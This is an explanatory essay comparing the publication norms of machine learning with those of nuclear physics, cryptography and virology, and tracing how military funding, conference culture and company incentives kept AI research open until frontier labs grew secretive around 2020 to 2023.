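# Why machine learning research stayed open when other dual-use fields were classified

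## What does it mean for a research field to be open, closed or classified?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Chatbots, translation software, medical image readers and some military drones all use it. For most of the field's history, researchers put nearly everything they made on the internet for free, including papers, software and often the finished systems. Other sciences with military or criminal uses faced more restrictions. The US Congress placed nuclear weapons research under a secrecy law in 1946. Cryptographers, who study codes, spent about two decades fighting the US government over what they could publish and export. Virologists lost public funding for some of their riskiest experiments.

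All four fields produce dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm. Software that imitates human speech can give a voice to someone who has lost theirs. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a case in which criminals used such software to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. Much the same software serves both purposes, so the argument is mostly about who should get it.

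Every field has publication norms, which are shared expectations about what its members publish, when and in how much detail. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) splits the choice into what a researcher releases (content), when (timing) and to whom (distribution). Norms can differ sharply even where the risks look alike. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Blaze came from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker, allow some time for a repair and then tell everyone. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. They had a point, since locks can't be repaired with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe, who recount the episode, put the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the first atomic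 bombs) at the secretive end of their comparison. People who look for software flaws tend to be the most open, and locksmiths and flu researchers fall somewhere in between.

Research fields range from open to closed, and machine learning was never fully open. Researchers strongly expected openness. They protested against a closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and major conferences began to demand code and data along with papers. Yet Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few researchers or labs always published a system that others could simply run, and that many left out details needed for straightforward replication. The reasons for withholding material were often practical or commercial and had little to do with safety.

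### Four ways to withhold knowledge

Classification is a government's formal decision that information is secret, enforced through clearances (official permission to see it) and penalties. The general US rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 (reproduced in the White House's *21st Century Government*). Only the president, the vice president and designated officials can make the initial decision to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. Information is Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". They can classify scientific and technological matters, including cryptology, which the order lists by name, but not basic research with no clear link to national security. The order applies only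 to information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce, so it doesn't cover most of what a private laboratory discovers with its own money. A separate, harsher law treats nuclear weapon designs as "restricted data", which is secret from its creation no matter who creates it.

A state can also leave knowledge public but make the research harder to fund or export. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly. It did not withdraw published papers or outlaw the same experiments in privately funded laboratories. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals.

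Companies can keep secrets without government involvement. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI finished GPT-3, a program that generates text, and sold access to it as a service. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back, but never received the program itself. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, treats this as both a way to make money and an experiment in governing a technology by watching how people used it and stepping in when they misused it.

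Scientists can also choose to withhold their own work. In 2019 OpenAI, then still a non-profit, worried that people would use GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to flood the internet with fake text. Although no law required it to, OpenAI staged the release, publishing a small version first and larger ones later while watching for misuse. A few other groups followed OpenAI in holding back similar models, but others undermined the effort by releasing theirs. This kind of restraint lasts only while nearly everyone capable of the work takes part.

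Outsiders can find it very hard to tell restraint from commercial secrecy. A company that keeps a model to itself may fear criminals, competitors or both, and in each case it has a strong incentive to cite criminal misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya raised this problem in 2019, when they called for institutions that would stop labs from using the risk of misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves".

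Open publication has rules too. Shevlane uses the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's term "knowledge-control regime" for any arrangement that assigns rights, duties and restrictions over knowledge. Military classification, patent protection and ordinary conference publication are all such regimes. Researchers who publish an idea at a machine learning conference can demand that others cite it, but little else. Unless they hold a patent, they have no say over who uses the idea or for what. Scientists designed the rules of open publication to help each other check and build on results, and made no particular provision for risks to the rest of society.

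### What there is to withhold in machine learning

A machine learning project produces an idea, a paper, code, data and model weights, and its authors can publish some of these and withhold others. The idea might be a new way to arrange the system's parts. The paper, typically about eight pages, explains the idea and reports how the system did on standard tests. Authors often post it online before peer review, as a preprint. The code is what ran the experiment, and Shevlane compares it to a biologist's lab notebook. The data are the examples from which the system learned. The model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

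The way a model is trained helps explain why its weights matter so much. A modern model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units in layers, each passing numbers on to the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Before training, the weights are close to random and the output is nonsense. The developers give the network an example with something missing, such as a passage without its next word, and the network predicts the missing part. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the next prediction in a similar case will be a bit better. Training repeats this process across billions or trillions of examples.

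According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for the largest models. In a second stage, developers refine the model for particular uses, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file containing a little code that defines the network's structure and, in Shevlane's words, "a very long list of numbers".

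Other people can learn what to try from a published idea, but they still need the engineers, data, chips and money. Published code saves them some of the engineering, though running it can take many weeks and a great deal of computing. Published weights let them download what all that spending produced. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and its developer gives up the controls OpenAI kept over GPT-3. The developer cannot monitor what people do with the model, cut off their access or recall the copies.

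Sharing research can give away more in machine learning than in nuclear physics. A physicist can publish a measurement of uranium without giving anyone a bomb, since a reader with bad intentions would still have to find the uranium. A machine learning researcher who shares a trained model so that colleagues can verify the results is also sharing the working machine. Shevlane writes that such systems circulate with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people receive them first as scientific objects and only later as possibly hazardous machines.

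Who gains from a publication depends on whether it contains ideas, code or model weights. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the biggest beneficiaries are people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to have found it on their own. A strong idea is most useful to expert groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code is most useful to less skilled groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and weights to people who cannot afford the training. A government with its own researchers and data centres might therefore learn more from a paper than from a free model, while a small gang of fraudsters might gain more from the model. Any rule about "publishing AI research" that ignores these differences will overlook some of these groups.

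Keeping a model's weights secret also does not stop others from copying some of its capabilities. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, and any paying customer can collect those answers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing model, but it helps others catch up.

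### Where the four fields stand

The common claim that machine learning stayed open while other dual-use fields were classified is only partly right, because it overstates both how open machine learning has been and how much of the other fields was classified.

| Field | Who withheld | What | By which means | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | Physicists, then the US Congress | Fission results, then weapons data | Voluntary silence, then a secrecy statute | 1940, then 1946 |
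| Cryptography | US government | Encryption software and some papers | Export controls and requests to see papers before publication | Late 1970s; largely given up by 2000 |
| Gain-of-function biology | US government | Mainly money for experiments | Funding pause, then funding rules | 2014 |
| Machine learning | Companies | Model weights, then also methods and training data | Company secrecy | 2020 for weights; methods by about 2023 |

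Only nuclear physics came under a secrecy statute, and that law covers just the part of the field that bears on weapons and nuclear materials. The US government does a lot of classified cryptography inside the National Security Agency (NSA), its code-breaking and eavesdropping service, but it never managed to bring academic cryptographers under the same rules. In biology, it mostly exercised control through the research it funded.

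The word "open" fits the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, only until some point between 2020 and 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of what large AI developers disclose, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may be due to the questions and companies added in 2025, but the score is low regardless of the trend. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people start using their products. Developers of open-weight models scored above the average. University researchers still publish much as they did before, so machine learning can fairly be called an open academic field whose leading companies are mostly closed.

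As of early December 2026, neither part is classified, though the US government is more involved with the industry's secrets than ever before. On 5 December, the frontier labs Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

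Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed people cited in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report of 7 December carried by The Jerusalem Post. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause but found it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and that it was helping the companies protect themselves from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*, 2026).

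A request is not classification, even when everyone agrees to it. But the NSA is considering going further, according to unnamed officials or insiders cited in The Jerusalem Post. They say it may seek security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and may ask to see any significant finding first. Governments often demand clearances from contractors on secret projects but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

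## How did machine learning researchers come to publish almost everything?

The US military started paying for AI research in the 1950s, when the field was only a few years old. This funding helped make the field open, because the military let researchers publish most of what they found. In the same years, it also paid nuclear physicists, but a law kept much of their work secret.

### Military money for published research

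*Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' history of government support for computing, traces AI research to two papers on chess-playing machines that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1950. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, invented the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and output "yes" if the total passed a threshold. Like today's networks, it learned by making small changes to its weights.

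The Navy's research office paid for Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron and publicised it rather than keeping it secret, showing it to reporters in July 1958. The New York Times headline was "New Navy Device Learns by Doing", according to CNA (2020), a research organisation that advises the Navy. According to the story, the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" and be conscious, though the reporters had only watched a computer learn to tell left from right. Rosenblatt published the method in a psychology journal the same year.

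In the 1960s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, then called ARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, became the field's main funder. Much of its money went to university laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language technology, remember this funding as "patient money" with no required deliverables.

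DARPA's early programmes rarely funded machine learning explicitly. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) explains that the agency would set a challenge and leave the method to the researchers. In 1971 it gave them five years to build a system that could understand connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a semantic error rate below 10%. One of the two teams at Carnegie Mellon built its system, DRAGON, on a hidden Markov model, which works out the most probable sequence of words behind a stretch of sound. The approach entered the open literature, and researchers were still using it nearly half a century later.

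### The common task method

DARPA later changed how it judged results, and this did more for openness than its grants had. The change grew out of criticism by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he criticized speech recognition too, in a letter to an acoustics journal that compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and taught nobody anything. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, recounts how most American companies and universities then retreated to very limited speech problems or left the field.

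Jelinek's group at IBM found a way to answer Pierce by running competing algorithms on the same recordings and having a computer score them, so that anyone could see which worked better. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at DARPA, applied the idea to competing research groups, an approach that became the common task method.

*Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes how the process worked. DARPA first consulted the researchers and published a detailed definition of the task. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, wrote and published the scoring software. Every team received the same training data, plus some test data to practise on. NIST held back other test data for the periodic official evaluations, so that nobody could tune a system to the answers. After each evaluation,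 the teams met and explained to one another and to DARPA how their systems worked.

In speech recognition the usual score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missed words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a speaker says 100 words and the system gets six wrong, misses three and adds one that nobody said, the error rate is 10%. DARPA wanted a measure that a smooth demonstration couldn't improve, mainly to convince sceptics that it was not paying for what Pierce had called "glamour and deceit".

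Many researchers hated being tested twice a year, and some told Liberman's colleagues that it was like being back in first grade. But the scoring software was public, and the same researchers were soon using it to test their own systems every hour.

The method encouraged openness in several ways, most directly by requiring teams that took DARPA funding to reveal their techniques. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, say the purpose was to let everyone adopt the winning approaches and avoid the failures. A team could keep a trick to itself only until the next meeting, but in return it learned everyone else's. This exchange was useful enough that groups with no DARPA funding joined too.

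The need for data also encouraged openness. Statistical methods improve with more examples, and in the early 1990s even the largest companies struggled to afford enough recordings and text. Jelinek had begun sharing the cost of dictionaries and translated texts with outsiders in the mid-1980s. In 1989 IBM gave away the aligned English and French records of the Canadian parliament that it used in its translation research. DARPA then paid to set up the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which has distributed language data since 1992. Its members pay a yearly fee.

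In 1987 David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine, began doing something similar for the rest of machine learning with almost no money. Aha collected datasets that researchers could use to compare their algorithms. According to UCI (2019), Aha waited until there were at least 25 before telling people about the collection, and later went to work on AI for the Navy.

Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, so this is a flattering insider's history, but it presents openness as a side effect. In a 2011 talk abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), Liberman describes a guard against fraud that turned out to be an extraordinarily good way to get researchers talking to each other. The interviewees in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* disagree about why scores became the main measure of research. Some credit the arrival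 of statistical methods. Others think the field had grown too large for people to judge work by knowing who did it. One blames Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and whose attitude, the interviewee said, was "show me the metrics". These explanations are compatible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that DARPA had the authority and money to make its preference the norm across AI.

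The Stanford statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that machine learning advances so fast because its researchers share data, share code and compete on public challenges. When all of these are immediately available online, a scientist can rerun another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and publish the result. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks it matters more than any particular technique. If neural networks had not won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs competed to label photographs, some other method could have played the same role.

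That's hard to test, and Alspector and Dietterich instead credit larger datasets, better algorithms and the graphics chips that made it practical to train big networks. ImageNet fits both accounts because it was a public challenge and a large dataset, with 1.2 million labelled images. Donoho's account doesn't easily explain why frontier labs have kept advancing quickly since 2023 while disclosing little. Money and computing power can evidently replace a good deal of sharing, even if the labs still draw on what universities publish.

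A public test also doesn't by itself require teams to disclose their methods. DARPA's contests had a separate rule requiring this, and most of today's public leaderboards have nothing as strict. A company can report a record score on a widely used test and reveal almost nothing about how it achieved that score.

### What the military kept secret

Secrecy began later, when agencies applied the methods. They could let researchers publish an algorithm while keeping secret whose records they analysed with it. Daphne Koller, a computer scientist at Stanford, received DARPA money in the early 2000s from a programme called Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery. In a sidebar to Alspector and Dietterich's article, Koller describes using probability to analyse links between people, places and organisations. This has an obvious use in intelligence, yet Koller's students published algorithms from the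 work, and a research community with its own regular workshops grew up around them.

DARPA handled neural networks in much the same way. *Deep Learning*, the agency's own account of a later programme, describes the work as basic research and notes that many of the results appeared in journals and at conferences.

Even the data was often published. The Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue includes material made for DARPA and for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Recent additions cover Dari, Pashto, Kurdish, Russian and Ukrainian. Readers can guess from the list which regions concern the sponsors, but they can't tell what the sponsors' analysts listen to.

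This arrangement made sense for the agencies, which wanted working speech recognition and translation and got them sooner because dozens of groups copied each other's best ideas. Foreign governments could read the papers too, but in the 1980s and 1990s that must have seemed a minor drawback, since the technology still handled dictation poorly.

### Conferences, deadlines and careers

In November 1987 about 600 scientists met in Denver for the first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and 90 papers went into its proceedings. The conference, called NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS since, is now the largest in machine learning.

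In most sciences, researchers present work at conferences before publishing it in a journal, and the journal article is what counts. In computer science, the conference paper usually matters most. Journals review papers on a rolling schedule, which can take a year or more, and a computing result may be out of date by then. Conferences decide by a fixed date because attendees need time to book flights. Conference papers are short, reviewers judge them on scientific merit, and accepted papers go online for anyone to read.

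Machine learning researchers organize their year around conference deadlines. They submit to NeurIPS in the spring, hear back around September and present in December. The deadline for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is in the autumn, and the one for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is in the winter. If one conference rejects a paper, researchers can revise it and submit it to the next within weeks. Shevlane describes people working on a paper for a few months, submitting it and moving on to another.

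NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions for its 2025 conference and accepted 5,290, or 24.5% (NeurIPS, 2025). Reviewing the submissions took 21,921 people. The 2026 main track has 7,896 papers, nearly 50% more than in 2025, according to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026). If the acceptance rate stayed the same, authors submitted about 32,000 papers. About 35,000 people are attending this December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

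NeurIPS (2026) has a special track for papers that journals have already accepted, to give them "increased visibility". The track includes 88 papers this year.

All this gives researchers strong personal reasons to publish. The first is credit, which is the main reward for an idea and goes to whoever publishes first. With thousands of people working on the same public datasets, a group that holds back a result for a year may well find that someone else has published it.

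Publications also help researchers get jobs and promotions. Shevlane quotes a 2022 Facebook job advertisement that asked for "First-author publications at peer-reviewed AI conferences", and reports that both universities and company laboratories consider publications when deciding on promotions. Doctoral students commonly build a thesis out of a few conference papers, and a student who did secret work instead would have little to show an employer or an examiner. Researchers also see their friends at conferences.

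Machine learning researchers shared their work without having to be ordered to. Shevlane borrows the philosopher Michael Polanyi's picture of science as many people working on one jigsaw puzzle, each watching where the others put their pieces. A researcher who withholds a result gets no credit for it and slows everyone else down.

### Free journals, preprints and public reviews

Conference papers were open mostly by habit, but researchers had to fight for open journals. On 8 October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal, publicly resigned. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. They wrote that fifteen years earlier, papers had been hard to distribute and a commercial publisher had been useful. Now the internet could carry an article anywhere at almost no cost, yet the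 publisher was charging institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120, none of which went to the authors.

The editors already had a journal to go to, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which Leslie Pack Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, had helped to found in 2000. Anyone could read it free online, and authors kept their copyright, so they could put their articles on their own web pages. Schölkopf (2021), in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, recalls that JMLR quickly replaced *Machine Learning* as the field's flagship journal. Volunteers run JMLR, and its submissions grew from around 30 a month in 2013 to well over 100 in 2021.

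Preprints let researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv, a free online archive, in 1991 so that physicists could read each other's papers before journals printed them. Machine learning researchers adopted it in large numbers in the 2010s. Posting a paper there gives it a public date, which establishes who was first while conference reviewers are still reading. Conferences generally tolerate this. As a side effect, peer review can't hold back a paper, because the whole field may have read it by the time a reviewer objects.

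Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, set up ICLR so that, from its first meeting in 2013, submissions and their reviews appeared on a public website, OpenReview. Readers can follow the discussion between authors and reviewers and can usually look up rejected papers. Many other conferences now run their reviewing through OpenReview, though not all of them make as much public. The foundation behind NeurIPS has given OpenReview $500,000, and NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* calls the site the backbone of the conference's peer review.

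Researchers opened up their code last and least completely. They often link to it at the bottom of the paper, and Shevlane found that reviewers view this favorably. In 2021 NeurIPS described including code as "best practice", not as a requirement. Researchers usually upload the software as evidence for a finished paper, and seldom develop it in public with outside volunteers as open-source programmers do. Donoho, by contrast, describes the typical machine learning article as a "highly stereotyped" press release for the data and code.

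The most public defence of the norm came in 2018, after Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge its readers. In late April, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, one of the forty who had resigned in 2001, wrote a statement against the journal. Signatories promised not to submit papers to it, review for it or edit it, and saw "no role for closed access or author-fee publication" in the field's future, according to the text on an Oregon State University website. By 15 May about 3,000 people had signed, according to a *Science* report excerpted in infoDOCKET's *Why Are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal and Shunning Others* (2018).

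The publisher argued in a reply carried by The Next Web that a highly selective journal costs a lot to produce and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. It also encouraged authors to post preprints, so most of the research would have been free to read. The journal launched in January 2019 as planned.

### Was openness an ethical choice?

Many researchers believed in openness, and some gave up something for it, as the forty editors did when they left the most prestigious journal in their field. Dietterich told The Next Web that free access mattered most to students and staff in poor countries, and that taxpayers should be able to read what they had paid for. Schölkopf went further in 2021, with a moral argument about the effects of AI. He said AI was changing whole societies, so for people to shape it well, "the world needs to know about the underlying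 technology".

But the principle was mostly about who pays to read. The 2001 letter covers subscription fees, copyright and the speed of the internet. The 2018 statement covers fees for readers and authors. Neither addresses whether some results might be dangerous to publish. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who later became some of the best-known people warning about AI, all signed the 2001 letter. Hardly anyone in the field saw a conflict between openness and safety then, so they weren't choosing one over the other.

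One way to separate principle from self-interest is to look at what researchers did when openness took effort or could hurt their careers. Almost everyone put their papers online for free, which takes little effort and brings in readers. Researchers were less consistent about sharing code, as Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019. Preparing code so that a stranger can run it may take weeks and earns much less credit. The 2018 boycott also required little sacrifice, because the journal had not yet launched and nobody's career depended on it. Jeff Dean, a senior AI researcher at Google, opposed the new journal but admitted to submitting work to established closed journals when they were "the most appropriate venue", so prestige could evidently outweigh the principle.

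Nobody outside the field tried to stop researchers from publishing, because early systems were too weak for officials to want to classify them. For decades the technology disappointed the people who paid for it. *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, suggested around 1970 that networks like Rosenblatt's were hopelessly limited, and government funding for neural networks largely stopped for about 15 years. Liberman recalls that even in the successful speech programmes, a 1% improvement was a reason to open champagne. Shevlane knows of no attempt to change how AI researchers share their work because of its risks before 2019, which was about when programs began to write convincing text.

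Still, harmlessness can't be the whole explanation. Software that identifies speakers or recognises faces had obvious uses for police and spies well before 2019, and researchers kept publishing how to build it. Worry about the future didn't change much either. Shevlane cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. They had later systems in mind than the ones in their papers, and the conferences kept growing.

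Researchers probably published mainly because of career incentives and funders' rules, and kept publishing for the same reasons after some of them had begun to worry. Principle had more influence on how they published, above all on the insistence that papers be free. Career pressure encourages publication only among people whose next job depends on their papers, and only while their employers let them publish.

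## Why did companies publish their AI research, and why did many stop?

From about 2012, more and more of those employers were companies. Geoffrey Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest that year, formed a company with no products and auctioned it to Google, which paid a reported $44 million, mostly to hire them. In early 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, for a reported £400 million, again mostly for its people.

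Companies could have required their AI researchers to keep their results secret, but until about 2019 most encouraged them to publish. They were competing to hire from a small number of researchers who wanted to publish. Most of the secrecy that followed arose because companies began competing to sell products built on the research, and every published method helped their competitors.

### Hiring people who wanted to publish

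In December 2013 Facebook announced an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, then a professor at New York University (NYU). The company wanted to use its "massive trove of data", according to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013). LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that Facebook had first asked for advice, then for names of other candidates. He took the job once Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, agreed to let him stay in New York and keep working part-time at NYU.

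LeCun could hardly work in secret while still supervising doctoral students, though he didn't list publishing among the conditions in that interview. Facebook also gave him "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the laboratory, he told The Next Web (2020), and he built it around open research. By 2020 the laboratory was publishing almost all its work and most of its code.

Until late 2016, Apple kept most of its AI research secret. Its researchers rarely published or spoke at conferences, and rivals used this against the company when recruiting. In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, to direct its AI research. That December he announced at the NIPS conference that Apple's researchers could now publish. Their first paper, on making computer-generated training images look realistic, appeared the same month and won a best-paper award at a major computer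 vision conference in 2017.

Economists have tried to measure how much salary scientists will give up for this freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. The main sample had 164 offers to 66 biologists, each of whom had at least two. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication and whether the biologist could continue earlier research.

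Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lays out the model behind the comparison. In words, it comes to this:

wage = ability × [basic productivity + P × (s × g − v)]

P is 1 if the employer allows open science and 0 if it doesn't. The letter g stands for the extra productivity that openness brings the firm, s for the scientist's share of this gain, and v for how much the scientist values openness. The open employer can pay less if v is larger than s × g, but pays more if v is smaller.

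Stern found that the open employers offered lower pay. Economists who cite the study usually put the discount at roughly 20 to 25%. The result held when Stern left out university jobs, which differ from company jobs in many other ways. When Stern ignored who had received which offer, the relationship disappeared or reversed, so the finding depends heavily on comparing offers made to the same person. It also assumes that all the offers were equally serious, and that open employers had no other attractions that the survey left out.

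The sample was small, and AI researchers may not behave like biologists. Biologists also differ a lot among themselves. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without compensation. Those who valued papers mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less compensation than those who valued advancing knowledge, and more able scientists wanted more. Secrecy would therefore be expensive for a company recruiting the very best people, but a rich enough company could still pay many of them to accept it.

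### Why publishing cost so little

In the 2010s a company could publish a method and still keep nearly all the profit. Google's parent company took in about $111 billion in 2017, some 86% of it from advertising. A rival who read Google's papers on language or image recognition still lacked its search engine, its users, their data and its data centres. Facebook was in the same position. LeCun explained in the NYU interview that the company wanted AI to work out what would interest each user. A competitor with the same algorithm would still have needed a social network to use it this way.

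Publishing also let company researchers join conversations they would otherwise have missed. Stern calls this a "ticket of admission," since a firm whose scientists take part in open science hears about useful discoveries earlier. This motive is hard to separate from recruiting because the researchers who most enjoy such conversations are often the ones a company most wants to hire.

Free software brought outsiders to a company's platform. In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, its software for building and training neural networks, under a licence that let anyone use and change it. Students learned it at university, so Google could hire people who already knew its tools. Outsiders found bugs and wrote extensions. From 2018 customers could also rent Google's own AI chips, which at first ran only TensorFlow programs, so the free software made this paid service more useful.

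Google had seen that publishing an idea without the code could let outsiders set the standard. In 2004 it published a paper describing MapReduce, its method of splitting a calculation across thousands of machines. Outsiders wrote their own version, Hadoop, which became the industry standard, and Google later had to adapt its cloud services to Hadoop's users. Facebook answered Google's TensorFlow with its own free package, PyTorch, in early 2017, and for a while the companies competed to give away the better tools. Within a few years, most researchers preferred PyTorch.

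### The transformer, published and patented

In June 2017, eight Google researchers working on translation posted *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Earlier systems read a sentence one word at a time, which was slow because each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer processes all the words at once and calculates how much each should draw on the others.

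The network turns every word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a word's query with the keys of all the words to get a score for each pair. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole sentence, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training works poorly. In "the animal didn't cross the street because it was tired", the network can learn to give "animal" a high weight when it processes "it". The calculation mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very quickly.

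Google published almost everything a competitor needed to reproduce the Transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" gives the size of each layer, the training settings and the hardware. The larger model took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips. The translation data was already public, and Google released the code. The larger model scored more than two points above the best earlier result on a standard English-to-German test, and a well-equipped university group could check this for itself.

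Google had also applied for a patent a few weeks before the paper appeared, and received it in October 2019. Shevlane notes that conference rules allow researchers to patent what they publish and that company laboratories sometimes do. The patent in principle lets Google demand payment from others who use the design, but Google isn't known to have sued anyone over it. Large technology companies often collect patents to deter lawsuits, since a rival that sues them can expect them to sue back.

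"Attention Is All You Need", Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer, greatly benefited OpenAI. OpenAI released its first GPT model, built from one half of the transformer, a year later, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Google also benefited, using a transformer called BERT to improve its search results from 2019 and building its Gemini models as transformers. All eight authors eventually left Google, most of them to found companies. Google brought back one of them, Noam Shazeer, in 2024 through a reportedly $2.7 billion deal with his company, Character.AI.

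Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but chose not to release it to the public. That decision contributed at least as much to Google's late start with public chatbots as publishing "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017 did. The paper built on open work by others, including a 2014 method for attention from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and other groups were close enough that someone would probably have found a similar design if Google had kept it secret.

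### When the research became the product

A 2008 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein helps explain what changed. In their model, an idea passes through several stages before anyone can sell it. Scientists like to choose their own problems, so a firm that wants to direct them has to pay extra. The extra pay is worth it only when the idea is close to becoming a product, and before then research goes better where scientists are free. The more the final product is worth, the earlier firms should take control. The model is about who chooses the research and doesn't deal with publication directly, but language models went through much the same change. Once people would pay for a chatbot, companies had good reason to keep its training method secret.

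OpenAI took the first big step away from openness in 2020, when it sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights private. It still published a long paper describing the model's design, size (175 billion weights) and mix of training text. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access: the income would pay for research, few outsiders had the computers to run such a large model, and it could cut off people who misused the service. In September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. Other customers could still use the service, but only Microsoft got access to the underlying model.

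OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The technical report is about a hundred pages long, mostly on test results and safety measures. It leaves out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how OpenAI assembled the data. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for the omissions. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason for the moment, though safety would become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in the past.

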